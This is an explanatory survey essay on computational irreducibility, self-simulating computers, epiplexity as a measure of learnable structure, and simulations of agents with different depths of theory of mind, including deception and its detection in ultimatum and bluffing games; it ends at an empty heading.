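Formalizing computational irreducibility requires a definition of "going through the same steps". Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, offer one and prove that if a system satisfies it, no computation of the system's n-th state can be faster than simulating the system. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), nobody has yet rigorously shown that Rule 110 satisfies this definition.

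The claim that irreducible systems are common is a conjecture. In 1985 Wolfram called it the thesis of his paper, and pointed out that the known ways of building universal computers out of physical systems were arcane. In *A New Kind of Science* he derives it from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which says that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any others. Wolfram applies the principle to people, and says it explains how we can follow definite rules and still, in a meaningful way, show free will. But the evidence he cites for it is mostly that simple programs make good models of natural systems, and the proofs about Rule 110 do not show that there is no shortcut to predicting human decisions.

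### A computer that simulates its own universe

*Simulation Inferences* argues informally that if a simulated universe needs n units, the universe that simulates it must have at least n + 1, because the simulator includes the simulated. It adds that the units measure information, so a simulator can be physically smaller than its target if it can compress the target's patterns. The argument seems to rule out a computer that simulates the universe it is part of, because the computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end.

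Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that self-simulation is possible under certain assumptions. His universes are deterministic, advance in discrete steps and consist of a computer and its environment. He assumes that the computer is universal and that a program could calculate the universe's state at any later time from the universe's starting state. He counts the computer as simulating the universe if it eventually stops with a full description of the universe's state at some chosen time, including the computer's own state.

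The proof relies on Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, which in effect lets a program use its own complete text. Each program is assigned a number. By the theorem, for any calculation Q(x, y) that a program can do with an input x and a program number y, there is a program, numbered e, that outputs Q(x, e) on every input x.

To find e, let S(t) be the number of the program that takes an input x and runs program t on the pair (t, x). S(t) is easy to compute, because this only involves writing t into a fixed template. Some program k takes a pair (t, x) and calculates Q(x, S(t)). Let e = S(k). By definition, program e takes x and runs program k on (k, x). The result is Q(x, S(k)), which is Q(x, e).

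To apply this, let Q(w, n) be the state at some future moment, say noon, of a universe whose environment starts in state w and whose computer starts with program n. By assumption, a program can calculate Q, so by Kleene's theorem there is a program e that takes w and outputs Q(w, e). A computer that starts with e in an environment that starts in state w can therefore take w as input and output the state of its own universe at noon.

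An example adapted from Wolpert shows why there is no endless regress. A laptop copies the initial state of its environment, and then, with nothing outside affecting it, only counts until noon. Its own state at noon is easy to describe because it is just the copied data and a counter that has reached noon. After noon the laptop works out the environment's state at noon, and at, say, three o'clock it finishes writing down both states. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating, because the laptop does no simulating before noon. He also describes a version that calculates continually, but it gives the universe's state only for certain moments, and always after they have passed.

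The delay is unavoidable. If the computer finished by noon, its memory at noon would contain a complete description of both the environment at noon and that same memory. This is impossible because, at least with the kind of encoding Wolpert uses, a description of the memory and something else is longer than the memory. A self-simulating computer can therefore work out what it was doing at noon only after noon.

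Karl Popper similarly argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that a calculating machine can't fully predict its own future, even if it obeys only classical physics. One of his reasons was that a machine can't have a complete and current description of itself, because writing the description changes the machine and gives it more to describe. He compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. Popper concluded that classical physics is in a sense indeterministic. This doesn't follow if "deterministic" means only that each state fixes the next, since a machine that can't predict its own future may still have only one possible future, which a separate, faster machine might be able to predict.

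Wolpert's result also requires that the computer can extend its memory by any finite amount, as often as it needs to, but his model doesn't specify where the extra memory comes from. The informal argument is correct for a computer with a fixed memory that must be able to write down any possible state of its universe. The universe has more states than the computer, because the computer is only part of it, so some states would have to share a description. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets his assumptions, and notes that cosmology might prevent it from containing a true universal computer. He also leaves open how long self-simulation takes.

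The paper also proves limits on what anyone could find out about such universes. By Rice's theorem, no program can always decide whether another program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Wolpert represents each universe by a program that calculates how it evolves, so no general procedure can decide which universes can simulate themselves, or whether one given universe can simulate another. Nor can any procedure decide, for every self-simulating universe, whether its simulation stays accurate forever or only up to some date. There may still be a proof for a particular universe.

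### Two agents that predict each other

Carol and Dan each place a coin on a table, heads or tails up. Carol wants the coins to match and Dan wants them to differ. Suppose each predicts the other's choice before choosing. Carol copies the side she expects from Dan, so the coins match if her prediction is right. Dan picks the opposite of the side he expects from Carol, so the coins differ if his prediction is right. The coins can't both match and differ, so at least one prediction is wrong.

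This proof doesn't rely on limits to memory, speed or program length, so no improvement in either player's abilities would change the result. The result does depend on how the players use their predictions. If Carol plays heads whatever she expects, Dan can foresee heads and play tails, and Carol can foresee that he will. If both players want the coins to match, they can both correctly predict heads or both correctly predict tails.

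Mutual prediction fails for another reason if each player simulates the other exactly. Suppose Carol runs Dan's whole decision procedure step by step, as fast as he does, and then needs a moment to make her own choice. Her procedure takes longer than his. If Dan simulates Carol in the same way, his procedure also takes longer than hers, which is impossible. This applies even if both players want the coins to match. Agents who predict each other correctly must therefore use some shortcut, such as knowing each other's habits.

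Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, studied a much more general version of the problem. His "inference devices" need not be computers, but they are part of the universe they answer questions about. Each device has a setup, such as the question someone has put to it, and gives a yes-or-no answer. One device "strongly infers" a second if it can reproduce the second device's answer for any setup of the second device. More exactly, for each setup of the second device, the first must have a setup which guarantees that the second device has that setup and that both give the same answer. The first must also have a setup which guarantees that the second device has that setup and that their answers are opposite.

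*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later paper on the same devices, states that no two of them can strongly infer each other. The proof is by contradiction. If device A strongly infers device B, A has a setup in which its answer is always the opposite of B's. If B also strongly infers A, B has a setup which guarantees that A is in that setup and that both devices give the same answer. The two answers would then have to be both the same and opposite.

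Wolpert concludes that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device, and derives similar limits on devices that control parts of the world. Strong inference requires one device to fix the other's setup as well as reproduce its answer. People who predict each other have much less control, so the coin game is a better guide to their situation.

Two separate universes that meet the assumptions of Wolpert's 2024 paper can simulate each other, because neither simulation has to finish before the moment it describes. Carol and Dan can't simulate each other this way, because each needs the prediction before the coins are on the table.

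### What coarse prediction still allows

The 3-bit machine that can't reproduce a 4-bit counter can still track it approximately. If the machine advances once for every two steps of the counter, it always shows the counter's value divided by two and rounded down. Doubling this gives a prediction that is never off by more than one. A machine with a single bit can always predict whether the counter's next value is odd or even.

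These predictions work because the features they track, such as being odd or even, follow a rule of their own. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such rules in cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell that kept only part of its information, and searched for a new rule that exactly matched the old one at this level. As *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains, simplifying the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton and then simplifying its output.

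They found such rules for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, including some automata that he considers irreducible. Rule 110 turned into a much simpler, predictable system. This doesn't refute irreducibility, because the new rule can't recover the details that the simplification removed. The new rule is useful only if those details don't matter to whoever is making the prediction, and in some cases the simplified automaton may itself be irreducible.

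Programs that imitate old game consoles can need far more processing power to be more accurate. According to *Simulation Inferences*, the processor speed needed to emulate the Super Nintendo ranges from 300 MHz to 3,000 MHz for a highly accurate emulator. A simulation of the 1972 arcade game Pong that reproduces every transistor runs at ten frames per second at most on a 3,000 MHz processor. Someone who only wants to know where the ball will go next could predict that from the ball's position and speed.

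Leaving out detail doesn't help Carol and Dan, because heads or tails is already a single bit. But if both choose at random with fixed odds, they can still predict how often each side will come up.

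## What a learner with limited computing time can find in data

A simulator starts with a description of its target, but a learner has to infer one from the target's behaviour. Even if a short description exists, finding it may take more computing time than the learner has.

Suppose a player in a guessing game picks a secret 128-bit number, called the seed, and uses a fixed program to stretch it into a million one-bit moves. The moves have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the program and the seed together produce them. But if the program is a pseudorandom generator, no fast algorithm without the seed can tell the moves from a million coin tosses, or guess the next move correctly noticeably more than half the time. Someone who knows the program could try every seed, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, and trying a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. The obstacle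 is time rather than the length of the predictor, since Legg's small universal predictor would eventually learn a sequence like this.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and whose existence is also a conjecture. A proof that one-way functions exist would settle the best-known open problem in computer science, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Software relies on the conjecture all the time. For example, Jax, a machine-learning library, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

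### Simple rules that no fast learner can find

Cryptography also limits what a learner can do with labelled examples. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant studied a learner that sees random inputs with an unknown function's outputs and must produce a rule, in any form, that works on most new inputs. They proved that if standard public-key cryptosystems are secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every Boolean formula (a combination of "and", "or" and "not") or for every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states).

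In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can encrypt as many random bits as she likes and give a learner the results as examples, with the encrypted text as input and the original bit as output. A learner that found a rule for predicting the bit behind new encrypted text, even slightly better than guessing, would break the system. Yet anyone with the private key can write such a rule as a fairly small formula, if the input includes some numbers calculated in advance from the encrypted text.

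*When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that, under similar assumptions, Boolean formulas remain unlearnable even when the learner chooses its own inputs. Questions do help with a single finite automaton, and Angluin had earlier shown how to use them to learn one efficiently. All these results concern the hardest members of a class. They show that a formula can be short and quick to compute but still hard to learn, not that a formula describing a person's habits would be hard to learn.

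A shortage of memory can have a similar effect, and proving this requires no cryptographic assumption. For example, a learner might see 1,000 switches and have to predict whether the number of "on" switches in some secret subset is odd or even. Describing the subset takes only 1,000 bits. A learner that can store about 1,000 random examples, or a million bits, can find the subset by solving linear equations. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that if the learner's memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of switches, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of switches.

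### Separating structure from randomness

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are both misleading about the player with the secret seed. The million moves have only 128 bits of entropy because only the seed is uncertain, but an observer with little computing time has to treat nearly every move as new information. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose two measures that depend on how much computing time the observer has.

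The starting point is a two-part code for sending someone a dataset. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and the second is the actual data, encoded using those probabilities. An outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so a longer program can shorten the total message by making the data more predictable.

The time limit applies to the program. Within T steps it must be able to calculate the probability of any given dataset, and also to generate datasets with the right probabilities. Among all programs P that can do this, Finzi and colleagues select the one with the smallest expected total

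|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the dataset and E is the average over the datasets the source might produce. The length of the selected program is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". The second term, the expected cost of the data given that program, is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure in the data, and time-bounded entropy what remains unpredictable.

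For a million coin tosses, a very short program that treats all strings as equally likely is as good as any, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. If the source produces either 0101… or 1010…, each with probability one half, both quantities are tiny, because a short program describes the pattern and one more bit says which version occurred. For a pseudorandom generator with a random seed, the results are provably almost the same as for coin tosses.

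As a structured example, imagine a target that meets one of 1,024 situations at random each time and has a fixed ten-bit reply to each, chosen beforehand by tossing coins. A record of 50,000 situations and replies is a million bits long. A table of all the replies takes up 10,240 bits of the program. With the table, only the situations are unpredictable, and encoding them takes 500,000 bits. The epiplexity is then about 10,240 bits and the time-bounded entropy about 500,000. In a record of only 100 situations, the table would save at most 1,000 bits, which is less than its own length, so the best program leaves it out and treats the record as random. Epiplexity tends to grow with the amount of data because more data makes it worthwhile to describe finer patterns.

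This calculation assumes that the program doesn't change while it reads the record. A program that filled in the table as it went along could be very short, but would need ten bits for each reply the first time it appeared. The total would be about the same, but the 10,240 bits would count as entropy instead of structure. The formal definition allows such programs, and breaks ties in favour of the shorter one. The amount of structure in the record therefore depends partly on the kinds of program considered.

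The definition also doesn't count the time it takes to find the program. Suppose the target computes its replies from a fixed 128-bit secret key, using a cryptographic function. A program with the key built in can replace the table, so the epiplexity falls to 128 bits plus the length of the function. But a fast learner couldn't work out the key from the record, so it would have to memorize the table instead. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) makes the same point more generally, describing epiplexity as a static quantity defined independently of how learning is carried out. This problem affects the practical estimates below less, because they count training time.

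What a learner can find in data also depends on what it already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, notes that a risk model can learn a great deal from a simulator of market crises. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data given that code can collapse.

Finzi and colleagues have proved only a small lower bound on epiplexity. Assuming one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, and that logarithm is about 20 for a million bits. Their claims that text and images contain much more structure rest on measurements.

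### Estimating epiplexity from training

No one can search through all programs, so the method uses neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's parameters would overstate what it had learned, since a network with a billion parameters trained on only three sentences has learned very little. The method instead counts the bits needed to reproduce the network's training.

The easier method uses the loss curve, which shows how many bits per token the network needs to encode each new batch of data just before training on it. The area under the curve is the total number of bits needed to send the training data this way. Subtracting the number needed to send the same data with the finished network leaves the area between the curve and the final loss, which is the estimate. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens, this area is a triangle of a billion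 bits, or 125 megabytes. With random data the loss never falls, and with a simple repeating pattern it falls almost immediately, so in both cases the area is small.

This subtraction isn't rigorous. Each of the two description lengths is an upper bound on the shortest one possible, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be a bound on anything. A program of the estimated length also may not be able to run within the time limit. Because slow learning increases the area, poor training settings can make data look richer than it is, so the researchers have to tune the settings carefully.

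The more rigorous method trains two networks, a teacher on the real data and a student on samples from the teacher. To send the student, the sender and receiver start with identical copies of it and a shared random seed, so both can generate the same list of candidate samples. The sender uses the teacher to pick a candidate and sends only its position in the list. Both copies of the student then train on that sample, and the process repeats. The number of bits needed to send each position is roughly the divergence between teacher and student, which is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities. If the teacher assigns a 75 per cent probability to the next bit being 1 and the student assigns 50 per cent, the divergence is about 0.19 bits, and it falls to zero when they agree. The estimate is the sum of these divergences over training.

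This method gives a real code for the student, but not for the teacher, and typically takes two to ten times as long as the loss-curve method. In *Requential Coding*, a follow-up from largely the same group, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out that the code never gets shorter during training, even if the student forgets what it learned earlier. They also expect that better teachers could shorten it substantially, so the code's length is better read as an upper limit on the length of the student's description.

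The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank similar datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally provides a signal for each batch that takes little compute and that training could directly optimize. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) replaces the final loss, which isn't known until training ends, with the current loss, and uses the result to choose data during training.

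### Automata, chess games, text and images

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on three cellular automata, each with a rule that fits in eight bits. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. They then estimated the epiplexity and time-bounded entropy of 100 million tokens of output. With Rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the loss fell quickly and both estimates were low. With Rule 30, the networks made no progress, so the estimated entropy was high and the epiplexity close to zero. With Rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher than for the other two.

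In all three cases the first row completely determines the last, so the last row's ordinary entropy given the first is zero. The authors conclude that computation can create information for an observer with limited resources. But running Rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells takes only 3,072 look-ups in an eight-entry table, far less arithmetic than the networks do. A short program that ran the rule would make no errors, so by the formal definition both quantities should be close to zero for all three automata. The experiment measures the limits of a transformer that has to predict the last row directly from the first, not the limits of every program that could run in the same time.

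The order of data can matter in a similar way. It is easy to continue "89, 97" with their product, 8,633, but harder to start from 8,633 and find the two primes, and nobody knows a fast method for very large primes. Ordinary entropy is the same in either order, but Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy depends on the order if there are one-way functions that only rearrange their inputs.

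They also trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on games from the chess website Lichess. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then its final position, which can be found simply by tracking the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer what moves might have led to it. With enough computing, the position-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, but with little computing the two versions gave similar results.

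A network of each kind was then trained on 50,000 further examples of two new tasks. The two did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first network was considerably better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The paper attributes this to a richer understanding of the board. A simpler explanation is that the position-first network had already practised the format of the judging task, in which the network is given a position and has to produce what follows, while the puzzles consist of sequences of moves. The results don't separate the effect of epiplexity from that of familiarity with the format.

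The researchers used the teacher–student method to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with one character or pixel per token and the same computing budget. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images, although the images contained the most information in total. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues later also found that text had higher epiplexity than images, and that random and endlessly repeating strings had far less than either.

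For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Suppose the part of the loss that depends on data falls as (D₀/D)^β, where D is the number of tokens and D₀ and β are constants for a given type of data. With unlimited computing, the area above the final loss then approaches

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

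With the listed constants, a trillion tokens of text come to about 90 billion bits, and a trillion pixels from 32-by-32 images to about 5 billion. If each image token stands for a more complex visual pattern instead of a pixel, the image figure rises to about 14 billion. The ranking of text above images is fairly robust, but the size of the gap depends on how the data is split into tokens, and a trillion pixels are not obviously the same amount of data as a trillion word fragments.

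Finzi and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why training on text produces skills that transfer so widely. They also reanalysed an experiment in which a network of 1.3 billion parameters did better on a range of tests when its training data were chosen by a method that favoured data with a faster-falling loss. The selected data had higher estimated epiplexity. These are correlations, and they stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a network absorbs, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task.

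### When the model must be larger than its target

The coarse descriptions of automata in the previous section were simpler than the originals because they left things out. But an observer with little computing time may need a longer description than the one that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life. Its rules fit in a sentence: a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. An observer with enough time can apply these rules repeatedly and needs no other model.

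Suppose the observer wants to know what a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells will look like after 400 steps, but doesn't have time to compute all 400 million cell updates. It can save time by treating some patterns as objects. A glider, for example, is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it will move 100 cells in 400 steps if nothing gets in its way. The observer needs to recognize gliders, blocks that stay still and oscillators that repeat, and to know what happens when they collide. Each of these facts saves time but makes the model longer. More kinds of object become relevant on larger grids, so the authors expect the difference in length between the two observers' models to grow without limit, though they haven't proved this for the Game of Life.

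The experimental evidence comes from Rule 54, which also produces moving patterns that collide. This time the networks had to predict 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly, and others wrote out every fourth row on the way there. With small computing budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. The step-by-step networks had probably learned to run the rule, while the direct ones had learned facts about its patterns. But the experiment measured losses and code lengths, so it doesn't show directly that any network had learned what a glider is.

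A predictor may also have to do more than its target because it can't see everything the target uses. A crime novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader who wants to predict the murderer has to reason backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version using sequences of eight symbols and a table that gave the probability of each symbol following each other one. The program that generated the sequences only had to look up these probabilities. A network that saw the whole table could do the same, and one that saw none of it had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence so far. When part of the table was hidden, the networks learned to do both, and epiplexity was higher than when they saw all of the table or none of it.

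In a harder version, the researchers hid up to five cells of the starting row of Rule 30 and asked for the row four steps later. The computing the networks needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they tried every combination. With enough time, trying every combination always works and takes only a short program. The researchers conjecture that when time is limited, no fixed number of extra bits is always enough to turn a program that generates data into the best model for predicting it, even if the predictor has somewhat more time than the generator.

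## Games between agents that reason to different depths

In a competitive game, unlike in most cases in the previous sections, the target is also predicting its predictor, so each player's best move depends on how deeply the other reasons. An agent's order of theory of mind is the number of levels of "she thinks that he thinks" it reasons through. Researchers have programmed players of different orders and had them play each other many thousands of times to measure how much an extra level of reasoning helps.

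### Rock-paper-scissors at different depths

Suppose two players have both just played rock. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, describe what agents of different orders would play next. An order-zero agent only keeps track of its opponent's moves, so it expects rock again and plays paper. An order-one agent puts itself in the opponent's position. The opponent has also just seen rock and will probably play paper, so the order-one agent plays scissors. An order-two agent assumes that the opponent has reasoned this way and will play scissors, so it plays rock.

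Each of these agents beats an opponent exactly one order below it, but more depth isn't always better. If the order-two agent's opponent is really of order zero, the order-two agent plays rock, expecting scissors, and loses to paper. If both agents look only at the previous round and never change their approach, the order-two agent keeps losing every other round and drawing the rest, whereas an order-one agent would win every round.

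The starting moves also matter. If the order-two agent had won the starting round with paper against rock, it would go on winning, because its predictions would happen to be right every time. Its idea of how the opponent reasons would still be wrong, so a run of correct predictions doesn't show that a predictor understands its target.

An agent can't represent an opponent of a higher order than its own. An order-one agent keeps one record of what it expects the opponent to play and another of what it thinks the opponent expects from it. An order-two opponent's choice also depends on what that opponent thinks the order-one agent expects, and the order-one agent has no record for this. Adding one would turn it into an order-two agent, which couldn't represent an order-three opponent. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, state more generally that agents with finitely nested models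 can't correctly infer the intentions of deeper ones. To do so, an agent would need a model of itself as the opponent sees it, which lies outside its own hierarchy.

This rule limits what an agent can represent, but an agent can sometimes predict an opponent whose reasoning it can't represent. In the example above, the order-two agent always plays whatever its opponent played last. A player who noticed this could win every round without representing any beliefs.

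### What each extra order gains

The agents in the simulations are more flexible than the ones in this example. They choose moves in proportion to the chance of winning, so an order-zero agent that expects a 50 per cent chance of rock plays paper half the time. An order-one agent combines its record of past moves with a prediction made from the opponent's point of view. Suppose it estimates a 20 per cent chance of scissors from its record, but is 90 per cent confident in a prediction that the opponent will play scissors. It then puts the chance of scissors at 92 per cent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) and plays rock 92 per cent of the time.

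No agent knows its opponent's order of theory of mind. Every agent begins as if it were order zero, and gains confidence in a higher order only when that order predicts a move that the lower orders did not. A learning speed between 0 and 1 sets how quickly an agent revises its beliefs. Each agent predicts its opponent by asking what it would do itself, so it assumes that the opponent learns at the same speed.

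De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent with an opponent one order lower for trials of 20 games, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of learning speeds. The order-one agent averaged as much as 0.9 per game, and its average was positive whenever its learning speed was above 0.1. The order-two agent did about as well against the order-one agent, although it needed a slightly higher learning speed. The order-three agent's average never reached 0.3 against the order-two agent. When the order-four agent played the order-three agent, whichever learned faster won.

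It isn't clear why the gains fade after order two. Longer trials of 50 and 100 games gave much the same results, so a shortage of rounds is not the explanation. The small number of moves doesn't seem to explain it either. After a drawn round in the original game, order three makes the same choice as order zero, because the chain of replies has come full circle. But the gains faded at the same point in a version with five moves, where exactly one other move beats each move and the chain takes five steps to come full circle.

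Theory of mind helped much less in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where two moves beat each move. The order-one agent's best average against order zero fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Knowing what the opponent wants to beat no longer reveals which move it will choose. But the result is partly due to the agents settling on a single predicted move. An opponent that wants to beat paper will play scissors or lizard, and rock beats both. Whichever move the opponent wants to beat, one reply beats both of its options, so an agent that kept both in mind could exploit this.

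De Weerd and Verheij, in *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, used a game that requires some planning. Two players each have tokens numbered 1 to 5 and play one per round. The higher token wins the round, and neither player can reuse a token. If an order-one agent opened the last game with a 1, it expects an order-zero opponent to open the next with a 2, so it opens with a 3. Order one again beat order zero, and order two beat order one by a smaller margin, about half a point less per game on a scale from −3 to 3. The advantage was largest when both players learned at the same speed, which is when an agent is right to model its opponent as a copy of itself.

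Higher-order agents also need more memory, which might have helped them on its own. De Weerd and Verheij conclude from additional experiments that memory doesn't fully explain the advantage. The simulations also don't penalize agents for the computation they use. If each extra level of reasoning carried a penalty, the best depth would probably be lower than the scores suggest.

### How predictability changes the benefit

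The value of theory of mind depends on how much an agent can learn without it. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, tested this with the game Colored Trails. Three players start in the middle of a board of 25 coloured tiles, and each tries to reach a goal tile. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of the same colour. Two of the players, the allocator and the competitor, simultaneously offer to trade chips with the third, the responder, who accepts the better offer or neither. A player scores 50 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each unused chip, and loses 10 for each tile short of the goal.

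An order-zero allocator only remembers which offers responders have accepted in the same situation, and doesn't represent the responder's wish to reach a goal. An order-one allocator works out which trades would benefit the responder and what the competitor is likely to offer. If it expects the competitor's offer to be worth 55 points to the responder, it can make an offer worth 60 and be sure of the trade, while keeping as much as possible for itself.

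The researchers gave the agents 1,000 practice games and then scored one more, repeating this 5,000 times in each of three settings. When the board, chips and goals never changed, order-zero allocators with an order-zero competitor gained about 15 points from trading, and order-one allocators gained 16.8. When only the goals changed, the responder had on average just 83 earlier games with the same goal from which to learn about an order-zero allocator, and theory of mind became much more useful. When everything changed each time, order-zero allocators gained nothing, while order-one allocators with an order-zero competitor gained 22.

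The last comparison exaggerates how much theory of mind helps. There are 5²⁵ possible boards, or about 300,000 trillion, and the order-zero agent keeps separate records for each one. It almost never sees the same board twice, so it keeps asking for all the responder's chips. A somewhat better learner could have noticed, without attributing goals to anyone, that responders never accept such offers on any board. The experiment does show that an agent with a general rule for what others want can cope with new situations, where a memorized table is no help.

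Orders two and three brought further gains in all three settings if the competitor also used theory of mind, and order four added nothing. Agents lost little by being capable of higher orders when their competitor was of order zero. In the unchanging setting, allocators of orders one to four all did equally well against an order-zero competitor, because they can notice that a deeper model is predicting badly and fall back on a simpler one. The order-two agent in the opening example lost because it never fell back on a simpler model.

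Competition between deeper reasoners mainly benefited the responder. In the unchanging setting, two order-zero agents gained 15.0 points each and the responder gained 21.4. With two order-two agents, the responder's gain rose to 28.1, while each agent's gain fell slightly to 14.4. Each order-two agent made more generous offers because it expected its rival to do the same. An agent can therefore gain by thinking one level further than its rival, even if both end up slightly worse off when they both try it.

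De Weerd and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved higher-order theory of mind to survive in complex and unpredictable environments. Their simulations show that the ability could have been useful there, but not that it evolved for this reason. They also found that order-zero agents sometimes learned to make better offers by copying competitors that reasoned more deeply. An animal might do the same and so appear to understand what others wanted.

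### Defences for the shallower player

Alon and colleagues used a 12-round ultimatum game to study how a player that reasons more deeply can exploit one that reasons less deeply. In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split it that way, and otherwise neither gets anything. The receiver knows that some senders make random offers, while others are selfish and offer more only after a rejection. It uses the offers to infer which kind it is facing, since rejecting low offers is worthwhile only if the sender is selfish.

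A deeper sender can predict this reasoning. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. From then on the receiver accepts even offers of almost nothing. Low offers don't make it suspicious, because a random sender is as likely to produce one sequence of offers as any other. In the simulations, the deeper sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

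The receiver cannot represent this strategy, but it can still notice that something is wrong, because a sender pretending to be random gains nothing unless it eventually behaves differently from a random one. For each type of sender it knows, the receiver generates 200 sequences of offers that such a sender might have made and compares them with the actual offers in two ways.

One check uses gzip, a file-compression program. If the actual offers compress much better or worse than the samples, they probably did not come from that type of sender. For example, a long run of identical low offers compresses far better than random offers do. The compressed length is a crude but computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The other check compares the receiver's total earnings with what it would have earned from the samples. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest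 of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, it rejects all further offers, so neither player earns anything from them.

This threat deters the deeper sender because the sender can predict it. To avoid setting off the alarm, the sender has to vary its offers and make some generous ones. In Alon and colleagues' examples, the sender's earnings relative to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. With suitable settings, the receiver's average income from a moderately greedy deceiver rose from 0.1 to 0.2 per round. Against a deceiver that insisted on keeping at least half, nearly all settings led the receiver to reject offers permanently. This left the receiver with less than 0.1 per round, but also greatly reduced the deceiver's income.

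The mechanism also punishes senders that deceive no one. A receiver should earn about 0.5 per round from a random sender, but even lenient settings reduced this to about 0.4, and strict ones made a false alarm almost certain. On these figures, the receiver gains about 0.1 per round against the moderately greedy deceiver and loses about as much against a random sender, so the mechanism is worth having only if deceivers are at least roughly as common as random senders. The researchers compare an oversensitive alarm to paranoia, which on this account could arise without elaborate reasoning about other people's motives.

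In their other game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. One of two payoff tables applies throughout, and the player who chooses rows may know which. The player who chooses columns has to infer it from the other's moves, because neither sees the payoffs until the end. An honest row player's moves reveal the table, so the column player can choose a column that pays both of them zero. A row player that reasons more deeply bluffs by opening with the row that would make sense under the other table, and the misled column player loses 4 points by its choice of column. But a column player that reasons more deeply still recognizes the bluff and wins 2 points per round by choosing a third column.

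When Alon and colleagues gave the bluffer the detection mechanism, it found that these choices didn't fit any opponent it could model. It then switched to the row with the highest worst-case payoff. This is the honest row, whose worst payoff is zero, so the deeper player could no longer win anything. This defence, known as minimax, requires no threat or knowledge of the opponent's plans, but it suits only games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the ultimatum game, a player who always prepared for the worst would miss the chance of a good deal.

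Another defence is to play at random, which in rock-paper-scissors means choosing each move with equal probability. The player's expected score is then zero against any opponent, however deeply it reasons, including weak opponents the player could have beaten. De Weerd and colleagues also point out that people are poor at producing random sequences. Partial randomness still helps. An opponent that can predict every move gains one point per round, but if the player moves at random in half the rounds and the opponent can't tell which, the opponent's average gain falls to half a point.

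*Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025) considers the extreme case of an opponent that can easily predict everything its target does. To exploit the target, the opponent has to collect information about it, run a model of it, and search for actions that provoke the desired response. The target can interfere at each step. It can keep adversaries away so that they learn less about it, act erratically so that the opponent has to run the model more times to get a useful answer, and ignore channels the opponent controls, such as messages meant to provoke a reaction. The essay argues for these defences informally, without experiments, and habryka admits that it leaves out some of the best options, such as hiring independent auditors.

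### Vinge's principle

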